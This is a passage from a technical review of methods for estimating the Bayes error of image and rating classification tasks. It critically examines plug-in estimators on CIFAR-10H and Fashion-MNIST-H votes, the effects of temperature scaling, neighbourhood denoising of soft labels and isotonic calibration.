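It was bound to disappear. Suppose 80% of an image's votes are for class 1. A classifier that outputs 1 disagrees with a randomly drawn vote 20% of the time, and one that outputs 0 disagrees 80% of the time. The smaller of these shares is exactly what the image contributes to the plug-in estimate. Averaged over many redraws, every classifier therefore has an error at or above the estimate, even one that has memorised the whole test set. (The average doesn't require any redrawing, since it equals the average share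 of votes against the classifier's output.)

The check therefore can't rule out overfitting. But it shows that a network with almost no errors on the original labels has an error close to the estimate when scored against the votes, so the change of labels could by itself explain the whole contradiction.

The remaining distance between a classifier's error and the estimate is more informative. It grows only when the classifier's prediction differs from the majority vote for an image, and it grows most when that majority is clear. The ViT's distance was small, so its predictions must have matched the majority on almost every image with a clear one. They also matched nearly all the original labels on the animals task. The original labels and majority votes must therefore agree on nearly all the clear images in that task, even though many individual votes differ from them.

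Ishida and colleagues conclude that networks have reached, or are about to reach, the Bayes error for CIFAR-10H. This conclusion is reasonable for predicting a randomly chosen person's vote. Even a perfect classifier's error would probably be slightly above the estimate, because 50 votes per image make the estimate too low. But researchers normally score their networks on the original labels, and the votes don't establish the lowest possible error on those labels. The error of the best classifier is the best available upper bound on the Bayes error there.

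### How the two sets of labels came about

The original labels began as search terms, whereas the voters chose a class after seeing only the shrunken picture. According to Recht and colleagues, the makers of CIFAR-10 picked keywords for each class, paid students to select pictures from Tiny Images, which were already 32 × 32 pixels, and then checked the students' choices. Ushio and colleagues therefore simplify when they say that one can regard the original images as though people had labelled them before the shrinking.

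The students and the voters both looked at small pictures, but they had different tasks. The students decided whether a picture fitted a suggested class, and they could leave it out if it was too unclear. The voters had to choose one of ten classes for every picture, with no suggestion. Someone told to expect a frog may accept a blurry grey picture as one, while someone who has to name it unaided may say "bird".

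Ishida and colleagues argue that the small pictures were harder for the voters, which made the votes more divided and raised the estimate. The ViT worked from the same shrunken pictures and still recovered the original two-class label almost every time, so the shrinking can't have removed much of the information needed for that. The votes reflect how well people use the information in a tiny picture, often within a few seconds. On average, participants spent 15 minutes on 200 images and earned $1.50.

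Careless clicks may also have raised the estimate. Suppose every picture were clear, but participants clicked a random class name 2.4% of the time. With five classes in each group, half of the random clicks would land in the wrong group, and the estimated Bayes error would be 1.2%, the same as the value from the real votes. The attention checks would not have caught this, because someone could fail a quarter of them and stay in the data. Nobody can tell from the estimate alone how much of it comes from careless clicks rather than hard pictures.

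An informal experiment from before CIFAR-10H found a similar mismatch with the original labels. In *Lessons learned from manually classifying CIFAR-10*, a blog post, one person labelled 400 of the images and agreed with the original ten-class labels on about 94% of them. The post attributes the disagreements to images that are "really unfair".

The original labels aren't a perfect record of what the pictures show, either. *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets* covers mistakes in the test labels of ten data sets, including CIFAR-10, and shows that they can affect which network looks better. On corrected CIFAR-10 labels, the smaller network VGG-11 overtakes the larger VGG-19 if the share of originally mislabelled images rises by 5%. A network that reproduces the original labels almost perfectly must also reproduce some of the mistakes, at least those that put an image in the wrong group. Its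 low error therefore shows that it predicts the data set's labels well, which is what the test error measures.

Estimating the Bayes error for the original labels requires adjusting the vote shares to those labels, for example by calibration, which a later section covers.

### Fashion-MNIST

Ishida and colleagues built a second set of votes, Fashion-MNIST-H, because CIFAR-10H was the only large data set they knew of with more than ten labels per input. The Fashion-MNIST estimate in the previous section uses these votes. Workers saw several correct examples of each class and then labelled ten random pictures for 6 or 8 cents.

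For telling tops, coats and dresses from trousers, shoes and bags, the estimated Bayes error was 3.478%. A ResNet-18, a fairly small standard network, had an error of 3.852% on redrawn labels. Part of the 0.374-point difference could be due to the limited number of votes. A difference of this size would arise if the network disagreed with a unanimous vote on about 37 images, or with a divided vote on more.

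Ishida and colleagues compared the estimate only with redrawn labels, so they could not have found the contradiction that appears with the original labels. Khandale trained a ResNet-18 on Fashion-MNIST and tested it on what appears to be the same task, distinguishing garments from everything else. Its test error was 0.15%, less than a twentieth of the estimated Bayes error.

Near-duplicates are again too few to explain this. *Training on test data* (2019) removed 5.98% of the Fashion-MNIST test images because they closely resembled training images, and the accuracy of simple classifiers fell by less than one percentage point. A random forest's accuracy, for example, fell from 84.4% to 84.0% on the ten-class task.

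Ishida and colleagues take the higher estimate as a sign that Fashion-MNIST is harder than CIFAR-10. They point out that its 28 × 28 grey pictures are ambiguous, while the originals are larger and much clearer. That could explain confusion between a shirt and a coat, but the two-class task doesn't require telling them apart. A few trousers may look like dresses, but people are unlikely to often mistake a sneaker for a pullover. Workers clicking at random on 7% of the pictures would be enough to produce an estimate of 3.5%. The researchers discarded answers given too quickly, but they describe no attention check like the one in CIFAR-10H.

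On the original labels, the order of difficulty is reversed. Khandale's networks had an error of 1.45% on the CIFAR-10 animals task, almost ten times their error on garments. The higher estimate for Fashion-MNIST may therefore be due more to how the workers labeled the images than to how hard the garments are to classify.

### Probabilities from a trained network

Most data sets have no votes, so researchers often use a trained network's probabilities instead. If the network gives class 1 a probability p, the plug-in formula averages min(p, 1 − p), which is one minus the network's confidence in the class it predicts. The estimate is therefore below the network's error rate whenever its average confidence is higher than its accuracy.

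Networks trained on hard labels are often overconfident in this way. The resulting estimate suggests that a better classifier could remove some of the errors, even if the network has already reached the Bayes error. Removing the overconfidence doesn't solve the problem, because when average confidence equals accuracy, the estimate equals the network's error rate and can't show how much a better classifier could gain.

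Training on soft labels reduces overconfidence. In the artificial tasks of Ishida and colleagues, training on exact posteriors instead of hard labels stopped the networks' estimates from being too low. When Peterson and colleagues trained eight types of network on CIFAR-10H vote shares instead of hard labels, the networks were far less confident when they were wrong and only slightly less confident when they were right. But anyone who has exact posteriors can put them straight into the formula, and with vote shares it is again unclear which labelling process they represent.

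Temperature scaling, the standard way to correct overconfidence after training, divides the network's scores (logits) by a constant T. Khandale proved that changing T can move the plug-in estimate to any value between 0 and 1/2 without changing any of the network's decisions (see the opening section).

The proof is short. The network converts a score z into a probability with the function

σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ).

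Since 1 − σ(z) = σ(−z), the smaller of the two class probabilities is always σ(−|z|). With M for the size of the score, |z|, the estimate at temperature T is

E[σ(−M/T)].

As the temperature T increases from near 0 without limit, −M/T rises from minus infinity towards 0, so each input's contribution rises steadily from 0 towards σ(0) = 1/2. The average therefore also rises steadily and continuously, taking each value between 0 and 1/2 at exactly one temperature.

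An input with a score of 3, for example, contributes 0.25% at T = 0.5, 4.7% at T = 1 and 18.2% at T = 2. The theorem requires that a score of exactly zero have probability zero, because inputs with that score contribute 1/2 at every temperature. In the made-up task, the 20% of inputs that are coin tosses would have a score of zero, so no temperature could bring the estimate below 10%.

The order of operations also matters when the network has ten classes. Khandale first merged the ten scores into one score for the two-class task, then divided that score by T. Dividing the ten scores first can change decisions. Suppose one group contains a class with a score of 2, the other contains two classes with scores of 1.5 each, and all other scores are low enough to ignore. The second group has the larger total probability at T = 1, but the first does at T = 0.5.

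Khandale measured the effect with ResNet-18 networks on eight tasks, using 11 temperatures from 0.25 to 5. Two of the tasks use SVHN, a dataset of photographed digits.

| Data set and task | Test error | Lowest estimate | Highest estimate | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, animals or artifacts | 1.45% | 0.15% | 19.0% | 130 |
| CIFAR-10, land or other | 1.73% | 0.19% | 19.3% | 103 |
| CIFAR-10, odd or even | 1.88% | 0.22% | 19.5% | 87 |
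| CIFAR-10, first or last five | 3.39% | 0.36% | 20.4% | 56 |
| Fashion-MNIST, garments or other | 0.15% | 0.016% | 15.9% | 980 |
| Fashion-MNIST, first or last five | 2.65% | 0.15% | 17.9% | 116 |
| SVHN, odd or even | 1.49% | 0.12% | 18.4% | 155 |
| SVHN, first or last five | 1.61% | 0.13% | 18.5% | 139 |

The highest estimates are all similar, so the ratios differ mainly because the lowest ones do. In every row the test error lies between the two estimates, so the same network can appear to have an error far above the Bayes error or far below it, which would be impossible. Among the CIFAR-10 tasks, the test error is highest for separating the first five classes from the last five, probably because that is the only task that separates cats from dogs.

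Even reasonable temperatures give noticeably different estimates. On CIFAR-10, the temperatures that gave the held-out labels the highest probability were between 1.33 and 1.39, while the temperature that minimised the average gap between confidence and accuracy was about 1.25. Raising T from 1.25 to 1.39 increases the contribution of an input with a score of 5 by half, from 1.8% to 2.7%.

Khandale also derives a formula for the whole curve, assuming that the scores of the two classes follow bell curves with means μ and −μ and standard deviation s. With Φ for the cumulative probability of the standard bell curve and λ = √(π/8), the estimate is approximately

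Φ(−λμ / √(T² + λ²s²)).

The model matched the measured curves to within 1.8 percentage points. That is close enough to show their overall shape, but an error of that size is as large as the estimates themselves at sensible temperatures. The fitted values of μ/s were between 4.6 and 6.0. Bell curves that far apart would imply at most about two mistakes per million inputs, whereas the networks' real error rates were between 0.15% and 3.39%. The model therefore doesn't capture the borderline and misclassified inputs, which matter most for the Bayes error.

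The estimate also depends on where the probabilities come from. For the animals task, it was 1.7% using one network, 2.0% using five together and 1.2% using the CIFAR-10H votes. The five networks probably gave a higher estimate than the single network because they disagree on some images, and averaging their probabilities makes the result less confident.

None of the three is a good estimate for the original labels. If the ViT's five mistakes are a fair sample of its performance, its true error rate is at most about 0.12% with 95% confidence, and the Bayes error can't be higher than that. The networks' values are too high because these networks are less accurate than the ViT and their probabilities reflect their own mistakes. The value from the votes is too high because it measures how often people disagree about the shrunken pictures.

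## More than two classes: denoising labels before estimating

Merging ten classes into two hides many of the disagreements between labellers. Jeong and colleagues keep the classes separate and try to remove noise from the labels before estimating the Bayes error.

With M classes, their estimate is the average, over inputs, of 1 minus the largest probability in the soft label. An input with posteriors 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 contributes 0.5. With two classes, this is the plug-in estimator of Ishida and colleagues. If the soft labels are exact, it is unbiased, and with probability at least 1 − δ it lies within

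(1 − 1/M) × √(ln(2/δ)/(2n))

of the Bayes error. For 10,000 inputs and 95% confidence, that is 1.2 percentage points with ten classes and 0.7 with two. The typical error is much smaller on easy tasks. Jeong and colleagues show that the variance is at most β(1 − 1/M − β)/n, where β is the Bayes error, so for β = 5% and ten classes the standard deviation is at most 0.2 points.

Swapping the probabilities of two classes in a soft label does not change the Bayes error estimate, which depends only on the largest probability. If a picture is mistakenly given 0.7 for truck and 0.2 for car instead of the reverse, the largest probability is still 0.7. This applies only to mistakes in whole soft labels, since flipping individual votes changes the classes' shares of the votes.

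### How additive noise lowers the estimate

Suppose each probability in a soft label has its own random error, which is zero on average. The largest entry is likely to be one with an upward error, so on average it exceeds the largest true probability, and the estimate of the Bayes error is too low. A large upward error is more likely when there are more classes.

Jeong and colleagues prove that, for large samples, the shortfall is at most the average of the largest of M errors. If the errors are uniform between −a and a, this bound is a(M − 1)/(M + 1), which is 0.33a for two classes and 0.82a for ten. For bell-shaped errors with standard deviation γ, the bound is at most γ√(2 ln M). Their theorem also allows the estimate to be too high, but Jensen's inequality rules that out, as it did for vote shares.

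The shortfall depends heavily on the input. With four classes and errors of variance 1/5, as in the paper's experiments, the formula allows a shortfall of up to 74 percentage points. The actual shortfall is 46 points for an input where all four classes are equally likely and about 4 points for an input whose class is certain.

### Averaging the labels of identical inputs

The first denoising method averages the noisy labels of identical inputs and picks the class with the largest average. Each label then contributes 1 minus its entry for that class to the estimate. If there are finitely many possible inputs, each one eventually recurs many times, the errors average out, and the estimator is consistent. The majority-class correction of Ishida and colleagues has the same form, but it needs someone to supply the most probable class.

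The method helps less when each input has few copies. Within a group of identical inputs, the contributions average to 1 minus the group's mean entry for the chosen class, and the method chooses the class with the largest mean entry. The estimate is therefore the plug-in formula applied to the averaged labels, and it has the same downward bias as with vote shares. For inputs with ten equally likely classes and two hard labels each, the estimate averages 45%, while the true Bayes error is 90%.

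If each image has a single vote share, there is nothing to average, so the method reduces to the plain plug-in estimator. Entering every vote as a separate hard label barely changes the estimate, though images with more votes count slightly more. Published results are consistent with this. Jeong and colleagues estimate 4.56% for ten-class CIFAR-10H, which is 100% minus 95.44%, the average vote share of each image's most popular class. Their two-class estimate for Fashion-MNIST-H, 3.48%, matches the one from Ishida and colleagues.

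### Averaging over a neighbourhood

Photographs and measurements rarely repeat exactly, so the second method averages each input's label with the labels of all other inputs within a distance r. It then applies the plug-in formula to these averages. This also works for hard labels, because a hard label equals the posterior plus an error that is zero on average.

The radius r can bias the estimate in either direction. Suppose half the inputs have a posterior of 0.2 and the other half 0.8, in two separate regions, so the Bayes error is 20%. With hard labels, a radius that includes only the input itself gives an estimate of zero. A radius that includes three labels from the same region gives an estimate of 16% on average, and one that includes ten gives 19.9%. But a radius that covers both regions makes every average about 0.5, which raises the estimate to about 50%.

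Merging groups with different posteriors doesn't change the estimate if the same class is a best choice for all of them. In the made-up task, merging the groups with posteriors 0.2 and 0.5 leaves the estimate at 18.5%, but merging those with 0.95 and 0.2 raises it to 36.5%.

With a fixed radius, more data removes the noise but not the blending, so the radius should shrink as the sample grows. In their 2024 paper on the false positive rate, Jeong and colleagues prove that a similar method is consistent if the radius shrinks to zero slowly enough for the number of inputs within it to grow faster than ln n. The proof requires a posterior that changes smoothly, inputs confined to a bounded region, and noisy labels that vary continuously, so it doesn't directly cover hard labels.

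### Experiments with four bell curves

To test the method, Jeong and colleagues simulated four equally common classes with two features. Each class was a bell-shaped cloud with standard deviation 1, centred at (µ, µ), (−µ, µ), (−µ, −µ) or (µ, −µ). The Bayes classifier uses only the signs of the two features, and its error is 1 − Φ(µ)², where Φ is again the bell curve's cumulative probability. At µ = 1, the error is 29.2%.

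With 2,000 inputs and r = 0.2, they found that their estimator outperformed the one-neighbour and spanning-tree bounds, both for exact soft labels and for labels with added noise of variance 1/5. But the comparison was unfair to the older methods, which need hard labels. The researchers made these by taking the largest entry of each soft label. When the soft labels are exact, this gives the Bayes classifier's output. Such labels have no randomness, so their Bayes error is zero, and a good estimator should return a value near zero instead of 29.2%. Drawing each hard label at random from the posterior would have given all the methods the same task.

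They chose a radius of r = 0.2 by the elbow method, which plots the results against r and picks the point where the curve bends. With the same radius but noise variances of 0.3 and 0.4, their estimator did worse than the older bounds at extreme values of µ. They attribute this to an unsuitable r. When µ is close to 0, for example, each input has only about 20 neighbours on average, which makes the estimate at least 14 percentage points too low at a noise variance of 0.4.

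With hard labels, the estimate reached the Bayes error after roughly 10,000 samples. At µ = 1 and r = 0.2, each input has about 47 neighbours on average in a sample of 10,000, close to the number of votes per image in CIFAR-10H, but only about nine in a sample of 2,000. A rough calculation suggests that blending at this radius raises the estimate by only about 0.2 points.

Ten thousand samples is 2,500 per class, more than the 1,000 that Wheat and colleagues recommend for two features. They were aiming for a particular error range, though, not convergence. More features would require far more samples. With ten features of the same kind, an input would almost never have a neighbour within 0.2, so the estimate from hard labels would be close to zero. Jeong and colleagues suggest reducing the number of features first.

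### The median of subsets

Jeong and colleagues also propose a version meant to withstand outliers (labels with very large errors). It divides the data at random into K equal subsets, computes an estimate from each and takes the median. A few outliers can distort only a few of these estimates, which have little effect on the median.

The breakdown point measures this protection. It is the smallest share of corrupted labels that can make an estimate arbitrarily bad within its range. For n inputs split into K subsets, it is 1/n for the plain average and about K/(2n) for the median. With 10,000 inputs and 100 subsets, 50 bad labels are enough to break the median.

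A single label can badly distort the plain average only if its entries can be very large. When the entries are probabilities, as vote shares are, one bad label among 10,000 moves a ten-class estimate by at most 0.009 percentage points, and 50 bad labels move it by at most 0.45. The median therefore offers little extra protection in this case.

However, the median's variance is π/2 times that of the plain average in large samples, so the median needs 57% more data to match the average's precision. It is also biased when the subset estimates are skewed.

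The simulation with outliers hardly tests the protection against them, because it added only 0.2 to about 5% of the label entries, while the ordinary noise had a standard deviation of 0.45. These additions also raise the entries by 0.01 on average, which lowers the estimate by one percentage point no matter how many labels are averaged. The denoised estimate still improved as the sample grew, while the plain estimate kept a large bias, but the improvement probably came from averaging neighbours, not from the median.

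### Ten-class estimates

The table gives the estimates for real data, where the median versions use about √n subsets.

| Data set | Classes | Average | Median of subsets |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10H | 2 | 0.50% | 0.44% |
| CIFAR-10H | 3 | 1.77% | 1.68% |
| CIFAR-10H | 10 | 4.56% | 4.40% |
| Fashion-MNIST-H | 2 | 3.48% | 3.47% |
| Fashion-MNIST-H | 3 | 9.32% | 9.31% |
| Fashion-MNIST-H | 10 | 28.25% | 28.16% |
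| MovieLens | 2 | 30.63% | 30.65% |
| MovieLens | 3 | 40.31% | 40.35% |

The two-class CIFAR-10H estimate is less than half of the 1.2% that Khandale calculated from the same votes. Jeong and colleagues group birds with the other animals, whereas Khandale's figure comes from grouping them with the artifacts. People evidently mistake birds for other animals more often than for airplanes or ships.

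Skewness is a simpler explanation for the lower medians on CIFAR-10H than robustness against outliers, which is the explanation Jeong and colleagues give. *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty* (2021) gives more than 80% of the images an uncertainty score below 0.1, so most of the Bayes error comes from a minority of ambiguous images. A typical subset of 100 images has slightly less than its share of these, and a few subsets have much more. The ambiguous images are part of the task, so an estimator should not discount them.

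Jeong and colleagues cite lowest classifier errors of 0.5% for CIFAR-10 and 3.09% for Fashion-MNIST, and both ten-class estimates are about nine times as high. They suggest that the classifiers may have overfitted to the test sets and that the labellers, who might not be experts, made many mistakes. As with the two-class tasks, the votes and the test labels come from different labelling processes, so the estimates do not set a lower limit on the classifiers' test errors.

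Careless clicking cannot explain most of the 28.25%. If people clicked at random on 7% of the pictures, that would be enough to produce the whole two-class estimate, but it would add only about 6 points to the ten-class one. The other 22 points or so must come mostly from confusion within the two groups, for instance between shirts, pullovers and coats.

Some of those classes may overlap, since a worker could reasonably call the same garment a shirt or a top. A network can learn the data set's distinction between such classes from 60,000 training images, while the workers saw only a few examples of each class. Similarly, Ishida and colleagues avoided CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, because many of the images fit more than one class, and the Bayes error is defined for inputs that each have a single label.

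### Are film ratings probabilities?

MovieLens is a film recommendation service run by the research group GroupLens. The data set contains 25,000,095 ratings of 62,423 films by 162,541 users (GroupLens, 2019). Ratings run from 0.5 to 5 stars in half-star steps. Jeong and colleagues wanted to know how well a classifier could predict from the film alone whether a user likes it. They rescaled the ratings to the range 0 to 1, dropped films with fewer than 100 ratings, and averaged each film's ratings. From these averages they estimated a Bayes error of about 31%.

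A rescaled rating is not the probability of liking a film. If every user gave a film 3.5 stars, its average would be 0.67 after rescaling, and the film would contribute an error of 33%. But the users agree completely, so a classifier could predict their verdict perfectly once we decided whether 3.5 stars counts as liking. A film that everyone finds mediocre also gets about the same value as one that half the users love and half hate.

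The estimate of 31% is largely a restatement of the average rating. If every film averaged above 2.75 stars, the midpoint of the scale, an estimate of 30.6% would just mean that the average rating was 3.62 stars. Dive into Deep Learning's *The MovieLens Dataset* shows that most ratings in a smaller MovieLens collection are around 3 to 4 stars. An average of 3 stars would give an "error" of 44%, and an average of 4 stars would give 22%. GroupLens' *MovieLens Datasets* reports that the distribution of ratings stayed surprisingly consistent over 17 years, so the larger collection is probably similar.

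Ushio and colleagues note that early soft-label methods, including this one, assume true posteriors or good estimates of them, which may be unrealistic. The numbers used here were not estimates of a posterior. A better two-class version would use the share of each film's ratings at or above a cut-off, such as 4 stars.

The three-class estimate of about 40% is easier to defend because it uses categories of this kind (0.5 to 1.5 stars, 2 to 3.5, and 4 to 5). If each rating counts as a hard label for its category, a film's averages are ordinary vote shares, based on at least 100 votes. The estimate then measures how often the best possible classifier would get a rating's category wrong if it knew only which film the rating was for. It applies to people who chose to watch and rate the film, and knowing their other ratings could lower the Bayes error considerably.

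## Distorted probabilities and isotonic calibration

People are probably more likely to enjoy films with higher average ratings, even though a film's average rating is not the probability that a viewer likes it. Ushio and colleagues show that soft labels that rank the inputs correctly are enough to estimate a two-class Bayes error, as long as each input also has one suitable hard label.

In this setting, each input has a corrupted (distorted) soft label and a hard label drawn from the true posterior of the labelling process of interest. The soft label could be a doctor's stated confidence, a language model's estimate of its own confidence, or a vote share from people who saw a blurred picture. For CIFAR-10, the corrupted soft labels are the CIFAR-10H vote shares and the hard labels are the dataset's original labels.

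The method uses the hard labels to correct the soft labels, then puts the corrected values into the plug-in formula. Like the estimator of Ishida and colleagues, it doesn't use the inputs themselves.

### Why calibration is not enough

Soft labels are calibrated if, among the inputs with soft label p, a fraction p belong to class 1. True posteriors have this property, but so do many other sets of labels. Ushio and colleagues give the example of two equally common classes that don't overlap. If every input gets a soft label of 0.5, the labels are calibrated, because half the inputs do belong to class 1. The plug-in estimate is then 50%, although the Bayes error is 0.

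Apart from sampling error, calibrated labels can only make the estimate too high. Inputs that share a calibrated label c have posteriors η that average c but may differ from each other. By Jensen's inequality, the average of min(η, 1 − η) over these inputs is at most min(c, 1 − c), the value the estimate uses for each of them. As with averaging over a neighbourhood, the estimate rises only when no single class is a best choice for all the inputs that share a label.

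This argument assumes that the soft labels contain no information about the class beyond what is in the input. If the labellers saw sharp photographs and the classifier sees blurred ones, the calibrated estimate can be below the Bayes error for the blurred photographs.

### The isotonic method

Isotonic calibration sorts the inputs by soft label and finds the non-decreasing sequence of values that best fits the hard labels in squared error. Here are eight inputs, sorted from lowest to highest soft label.

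| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard label | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Calibrated value | 0 | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 2/3 | 2/3 | 2/3 | 1 |
| Contribution to the estimate | 0 | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 0 |

The usual algorithm, called pool adjacent violators, starts from the hard labels and looks for a value that is higher than the next one. It replaces both with their average and repeats this until the sequence never decreases. In the example, the 1 and 0 in positions 3 and 4 both become 1/2. The 1 and 0 in positions 6 and 7 also become 1/2, but the value in position 5 is still 1, so the algorithm replaces all three with their average, 2/3.

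The contributions add up to 2, and dividing by eight inputs gives an estimated Bayes error of 25%.

When several inputs have the same soft label, as often happens with vote shares, they should all get the same calibrated value. Otherwise their arbitrary order would affect the result.

### The estimate as the error rate of a cut-off

The isotonic estimate equals the lowest error rate, on these hard labels, of any classifier that outputs 1 when the soft label is above a single cut-off and 0 when it is below. In the example, a cut-off between positions 4 and 5 gives two mistakes out of eight, in positions 3 and 7. No other cut-off gives fewer, so the estimate is 25%.

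The following proof is derived from the algorithm and does not appear in the paper. Isotonic calibration divides the sorted inputs into blocks, and each block's value is its share of 1s. Each block therefore contributes its number of minority labels to the estimate, before dividing by the total number of inputs. If the cut-off is where the block values reach 1/2, the classifier outputs the majority label in every block. Its mistakes are then exactly the minority labels, so its error rate equals the estimate.

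Moving the cut-off can't reduce the number of mistakes. Moving it to the left changes the output from 0 to 1 for some inputs, all in blocks where 1s are a minority. If the new cut-off falls inside a block, the output changes only for the right-hand part of that block. The share of 1s there is no higher than in the whole block, because otherwise the algorithm would have split the block. The change therefore affects more 0s than 1s and adds mistakes. By the same reasoning, moving the cut-off to the right never removes mistakes.

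This explains why only the order of the soft labels matters. Any strictly increasing distortion keeps the order, so the possible cut-offs divide the inputs in the same ways. Temperature scaling, for example, changes a two-class network's plug-in estimate but leaves the isotonic estimate unchanged.

It also explains why small samples give estimates that are too low. If the order is right, the Bayes classifier is one of the available cut-offs. The best cut-off on a sample makes no more mistakes on it than the Bayes classifier does, so the average estimate can't exceed the Bayes error. If every posterior is almost exactly 1/2 and all the soft labels differ, the average estimate is 12.5% with two inputs, 42.5% with 100 and 49.2% with 10,000, against a Bayes error of 50%. The bias is usually much smaller than this. In the made-up task, where only a fifth of the inputs are coin tosses and each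 group shares one soft label, 1,000 inputs give an average estimate of about 17.9% instead of 18.5%.

Choosing the cut-off on half the data and counting its mistakes on the other half gives a second estimate, which errs in the other direction. This estimate is the error rate of a classifier on new labels, so its average can't be below the Bayes error.

If the order is wrong, the isotonic estimate can be too high even with unlimited data, because there may be no cut-off that matches the Bayes classifier. In the made-up task, soft labels that rank the 0.2 group above the 0.95 group give an estimate of 36.5%, which is the error rate of always outputting 1. Ordering mistakes affect the estimate only if they put inputs on the wrong side of the best cut-off. Misplacing the coin-toss group has no effect as long as the 0.95 group ranks above the 0.2 group, because some cut-off still makes the best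 choice for every input.

A correct order is still a strong assumption, because anyone who has soft labels in the right order already has the Bayes classifier, except for the cut-off. With real soft labels and plenty of data, it is safer to read the estimate as an upper bound on the Bayes error.

### What the theorems guarantee

Ushio and colleagues assume in their main theorem that every corrupted soft label equals f(η) for the same increasing function f. They prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the isotonic estimate from n inputs differs from the Bayes error by at most

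C(n^(−1/3) + √(ln(1/δ)/n)),

where C is a constant whose value they don't give. The estimator is therefore consistent, and f can be unknown. Ishida and colleagues needed the exact posteriors, which is the special case where f changes nothing.

The proof first shows that the error of the estimate is at most the root mean square error of the calibrated labels plus the sampling error that would remain with exact posteriors. It then bounds the calibrated labels' error with a new result on isotonic regression for binary labels. That error shrinks like n^(−1/3), so halving it takes eight times as many inputs.

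The cut-off description gives a better convergence rate for the Bayes error estimate, though this derivation is also not in the paper. By a standard result in learning theory, the error rates of all cut-offs, measured on the same n labels, are simultaneously within a constant times 1/√n of their true values. The lowest measured error rate is therefore equally close to the lowest true one, which is the Bayes error if the distorted probabilities put the inputs in the right order. At this rate, halving the estimation error takes only four times as many inputs. The calibrated values converge more slowly, but most of their errors don't affect where the best cut-off lies.

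Another theorem covers soft labels that also contain random noise, so that each equals f(η) + ε. The noise ε must average zero and have a standard deviation of at most σ, and the slope of f must be at least some positive number everywhere. The bound becomes

C′(σ + n^(−1/3) + √(ln(1/δ)/n)).

Adding more inputs doesn't reduce the term σ. For vote shares based on m votes, σ is at most 1/(2√m), or about 0.07 with 50 votes. That allows an error of 7 percentage points even before multiplying by C′.

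The actual effect of noise is probably much smaller. Noise changes the estimate mainly by moving inputs across the best cut-off, and the inputs it can move have posteriors near 1/2, where a wrong output adds little error. If the posteriors are spread smoothly around 1/2, the share of inputs that cross and the average error added by each crossing are both roughly proportional to σ, so the total effect is roughly proportional to σ², which is 0.005 for 50 votes.

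The noise must also be independent of the hard label given the posterior. This condition fails if the hard label is one of the votes used to compute the soft label. If a single vote were used for both, the estimate would always be zero.

### Tests on artificial data

Ushio and colleagues drew 10,000 points from two overlapping bell-shaped clusters, with 40% of the points in class 1. The Bayes error of this task is 7.7%. They pulled the posteriors towards 1/2, as a temperature of 2 would, and also shifted them so that a posterior of 0.5 became 0.7. Without calibration, the plug-in formula gives about 17% on average from these distorted values. Every calibration method they tried removed most of this overestimate, and the methods still worked when the researchers changed the strength of the distortion or made the soft labels overconfident.

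The next experiment added noise by replacing each distorted probability with the average of 3 to 100 simulated votes. With underconfident votes, the uncalibrated estimate got worse as the number of votes increased. This is because averaging only a few noisy votes lowers the estimate, which partly offsets the upward error from underconfidence, and averaging more votes removes this offset.

The researchers also tested overconfident votes, whose distortion is almost flat near 0 and 1 and so violates the noise theorem's condition on the slope. Isotonic calibration still worked well. The cut-off description suggests this is because the flat parts scramble the order only among inputs that almost certainly belong to one class, which doesn't move them across the cut-off.

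Ushio and colleagues tested the assumption about order by adding random errors that swapped the order of some inputs. As long as fewer than 2.5% of all pairs were in the wrong order, the estimates were almost indistinguishable from the true Bayes error. When they also simulated 50 votes per input, the isotonic estimates were still fairly close if the underlying order was nearly right.

### CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST

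Ushio and colleagues calibrated the vote shares for CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST to the original test labels. They counted birds as animals in CIFAR-10. For comparison, they also trained a ResNet-18 on Fashion-MNIST.

The raw votes led to severe overestimates on both data sets. Calibration made the estimates far more reasonable, except for histogram binning on Fashion-MNIST. Histogram binning sorts the inputs by soft label, divides them into bins of equal size and gives each input the share of 1s in its bin. With 25 bins, the estimate was well above the ResNet's test error.

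Calibration helps because the majority vote nearly always matches the original label, even though many individual votes differ from it. On CIFAR-10, the isotonic estimate equals the share of the 10,000 images for which the best cut-off on the vote share assigns a different class from the original label. It would match the Vision Transformer's 0.05% error only if there were five such images.

The estimate is therefore a limited check on whether a network's test error is suspiciously low. A network whose test error is clearly below the isotonic estimate may have memorised test labels, but it may also just rank small images better than people do.

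### Comparing calibration methods

An estimate can be close to a network's test error and still be wrong, so Ushio and colleagues also compared the methods using FeeBee, which adds known noise to the hard labels and checks whether the estimates rise as they should. Besides the two image sets, they used three ChaosNLI collections of about 1,500 language problems each, with 100 votes per problem, and 32,829 conference submissions with reviewers' scores and final decisions.

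Two of the methods fit a curve with a fixed form. Platt scaling uses an S-shaped curve with two adjustable numbers, and beta calibration uses a more flexible curve with three. The table shows how far, on average, each method's estimates fell outside FeeBee's bounds, in percentage points. Unlike Renggli and colleagues, the researchers did not rescale these scores.

| Method | CIFAR-10 | Fashion-MNIST | SNLI | MNLI | AbductiveNLI | Peer review |
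|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Isotonic | 0.31 | 0.24 | 0.29 | 0.15 | 0.12 | 0.01 |
| Platt scaling | 0.28 | 0.26 | 0.31 | 0.15 | 0.08 | 0.00 |
| Histogram, 10 bins | 0.32 | 0.25 | 0.28 | 0.21 | 0.14 | 0.01 |
| Histogram, 25 bins | 0.25 | 0.83 | 0.36 | 0.32 | 0.36 | 0.02 |
| Histogram, 50 bins | 0.32 | 0.33 | 0.52 | 0.42 | 0.56 | 0.03 |
| Histogram, 100 bins | 0.33 | 0.37 | 0.71 | 0.67 | 0.81 | 0.06 |
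| Beta calibration | 2.40 | 8.80 | 1.39 | 0.38 | 5.40 | 0.01 |

Isotonic calibration and Platt scaling did well on every data set. The good result for Platt scaling puzzled the researchers, because its usual justification assumes scores that can take any value, while soft labels must lie between 0 and 1. Platt scaling also has no guarantee like the one for isotonic calibration. We can learn little about any of the methods from the peer-review scores, because the reference error there is that of a reviewer who rejects every paper, which makes the bounds very wide.

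Histogram binning was sensitive to the number of bins. On the language problems, using 100 bins leaves only about 15 labels in each bin. An estimate based on each bin's share of 1s is then too low, for the same reason that an estimate based on a small number of votes is too low.

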